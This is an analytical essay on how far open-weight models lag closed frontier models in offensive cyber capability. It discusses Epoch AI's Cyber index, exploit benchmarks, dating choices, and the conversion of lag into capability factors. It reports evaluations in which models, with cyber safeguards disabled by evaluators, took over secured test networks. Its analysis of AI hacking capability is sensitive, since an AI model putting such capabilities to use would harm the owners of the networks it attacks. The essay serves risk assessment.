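Epoch AI built its Cyber Epoch Capabilities Index (Cyber ECI) in June 2026 because people disagreed about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had treated the model as too dangerous for general release, but sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests.

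The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They include AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks, Cybench, CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, as well as 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one focuses on defence.

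Like Epoch AI's general index, the cyber index uses item response theory, so it can rate a model that has been run on only a few of the tests. The rating could be much too high or too low if the model is unusually good or bad at those few.

Epoch AI also adjusts for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code, so the index treats 65% as a perfect score. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 of the 869 tasks, which is 15% of the total but 23% of those the index counts as solvable. For CyberGym, the index treats 95% as perfect because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. Epoch AI suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95% and that the best models have already reached it.

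The benchmarks count success in different ways. Some average the results of single attempts, while others give credit if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. This matters little as long as all models get the same number of attempts on a given test, because the extra attempts make that test easier for all of them.

In June, the index placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend that closed models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Early comparisons did not show this difference, partly because both models scored near the maximum on the tests. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

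### Why GLM-5.3 looks further behind on the index

Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag seems to conflict with Anthropic's test. In that test, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Most of the conflict comes from the dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a Cyber ECI of 160 for GLM-5.3, between the scores of GPT-5.4 and the two leading closed models of April. The table gives the distance to each of these models, measured in two ways, on the assumption that Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

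| Closed model | Cyber ECI | Released | Months before GLM-5.3's weights | Months before 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 165 | 7 April (partners only) | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April | 4.2 | 6.0 |

Mantell and Stewart write that GLM-5.3 is roughly where the closed frontier was six to seven months ago. That matches the release dates only when counting back from October, about eight weeks after the weights became public. Counting back from the weights' release gives a lag of four to six months, which agrees fairly well with CAISI's estimate of four months and with Anthropic's test.

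A smaller gap remains, with GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview on the index. Anthropic's test covered one skill, while the index also draws on long attacks, where open models have been weaker. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, so even if every run of those three had succeeded, its rate would be 23%. This comparison is rough because Irregular may not have given both models the same scenarios.

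Anthropic's test was also too small to rule out a real lead for Mythos Preview of up to 6 percentage points, or about 50% more successes than GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index's scores come from only a few tests.

An error in a model's score changes the calculated lag more when the frontier was rising slowly. The frontier rose 8 points in the 33 days between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, so within that stretch a 5-point error would move the matching date by only three weeks. The next 6 points took several months, so the same error in that range could make an open model look several months closer to the frontier or further from it.

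### Which dates to subtract

A closed model exists before the public hears about it, so the lag depends on the date it is counted from. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to selected partners. GLM-5.3's weights were released 6.4 months after the assumed end of training, 4.7 months after the April announcement and 2.6 months after the release of Fable 5.

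The best figure to use depends on the purpose. The February date is best for judging how far ahead Anthropic was technically. Its partners had 4.7 months to repair their software before anyone could download a similar model. A company outside the programme had only 2.6 months with Fable 5. However, GPT-5.5, nearly as strong as Mythos Preview on the index, had been on sale since April.

The end date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but did not release its weights until 4 November, according to Raschka. The later date is better for measuring the lag in private misuse, because until then Moonshot could monitor and ban users.

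A lag also grows by one day every day until a better open model arrives. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If open models arrive every *R* months and each is *L* months behind at release, the average lag over time is *L* + *R*/2. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 appeared two months apart, and CAISI put each about four months behind. If that pattern continued, the lag would range from four to six months and average five. Estimates made on release day therefore slightly understate the usual lag.

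AISI compares an open model with individual closed ones, so its results also depend on when those closed models were released. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average during the recent period of agent models. Comparing the open model with the next closed model up or down can therefore change the lag by more than a month and a half.

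Fitting a line through the closed models, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, avoids this rounding but works badly after a jump in capability. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, that line would not have reached its level until November. An open model that equalled Mythos Preview in September would have been two months ahead of the line but five months behind Mythos Preview itself. Refitting the line to include the jump would reduce the problem, but the calculated lag would then depend on how much weight one exceptional model gets.

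### What counts as catching up

The choice of test can affect the calculated lag more than the choice of dates. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had no lag on CyberGym, a nearly saturated test, when the company announced the model. On ExploitBench, it was more than 20 points behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek reported the gap with Anthropic's model.

The lag also depends on the length of the attack. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the main simulated network.

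Kimi K3's measured lag depends on whether the evaluator uses its best run or its average run. Mythos Preview was the first closed model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and K3 completed it in UK AISI and CAISI's July tests. Measured by first completion, open models were a little over three months behind. But K3's average run still fell short of the leading closed models' average, reaching step 17 compared with 28.5.

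The first success also depends partly on luck. If K3's true success rate is 10%, the evaluators had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no takeover in ten runs and concluding that open models couldn't yet achieve one.

The best run is the more relevant measure for a criminal who can try hundreds of poorly defended networks, while the average across runs is more relevant for an attacker who gets only one chance at a closely watched network.

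### From months to capability

A lag of six months means little without knowing how much models improve in six months. If ability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A model's ability can be measured by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. AISI reportedly estimates that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months on cyber tasks. The evaluation organisation METR reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

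| Lag | Factor if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Factor if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 3.3 | 4.7 |

With a six-month lag and the faster doubling time, a closed model could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as an open one could. When the closed model can handle tasks that take an expert 16 hours, the open model could handle tasks that take about 5 hours.

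The capability gap can widen even when the lag in months stays constant. If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to 3.6 while the lag stayed at six months, the closed models' advantage would grow from 2.4 times to 3.2 times. To keep it at 2.4 times, open models would have to reduce their lag to 4.6 months.

By the same calculation, it is unclear how much open models gained between AISI's two estimates. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 5.5 months means open models are behind by a factor of about 2.25 in capability. A lag of 8 months gives the same factor if ability doubles every 6.8 months. If cyber ability was doubling more slowly than that in 2025, the gap in capability widened even though the lag in months shrank.

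On Epoch AI's general index, which covers AI ability as a whole, the gap in points may also have grown much faster than the lag in months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points, similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the gap at 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI recalculated the index in between. On the May scale, o3 and GPT-5 are less than 3 points apart, so the gap may have nearly tripled while the average lag rose only from three months to four. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores of individual models are uncertain by several points.

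The conversion is limited because doubling times describe a smooth trend, while hacking ability jumped in April 2026. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can complete tasks twice as long may cause little extra harm if it fails at the same obstacle as the weaker model, or a great deal if only the stronger one can escape a browser's sandbox.

### Whether the lag will shrink, hold or grow

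Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed developer found a new way to make models more useful. Rivals then worked out the method and caught up. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to R1-0528. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

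Three eras are very few data points, and the pattern depends on which closed model begins each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by about 30% instead of almost half. Their tests also measured general agent work, not hacking. They still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work, although K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

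GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that open models can catch up quickly in hacking, because Z.ai needed only two months and no new base model. In June, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Z.ai's chief executive expected GLM to reach Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027. GLM-5.3 nearly reached that level at building exploits in August. Each open release also gives other developers a better model to distill from.

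The measured lag could shrink even if open developers got no faster. Closed developers often hold models back for safety testing. OpenAI, for example, waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. If these delays grow, open models will appear closer to the public frontier while remaining just as far behind closed developers' internal models.

Other evidence suggests that the frontier is still moving away from open models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, which is a larger gap than the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network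 in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best closed models of the summer, never took it over.

Closed developers can also slow imitation by restricting access to their strongest hacking models and hiding the models' reasoning. Some open developers have also begun to limit their models' cyber capability. Moonshot removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training, though this had only a small effect on the results of Moonshot's own test.

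The lag in months seems more likely to hold than to change sharply over the next few releases. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were both four months behind the frontier, so Z.ai kept pace through some of the largest jumps AISI had observed. Even if the lag stays the same, the gap in capability will probably widen because frontier models are improving so fast. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

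This estimate can be checked against GPT-6 Astra, which was public by 23 October. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should match its hacking skill by late May 2027. Solving Zero Energy would be a demanding test of that, because open models have lagged most on long attacks.
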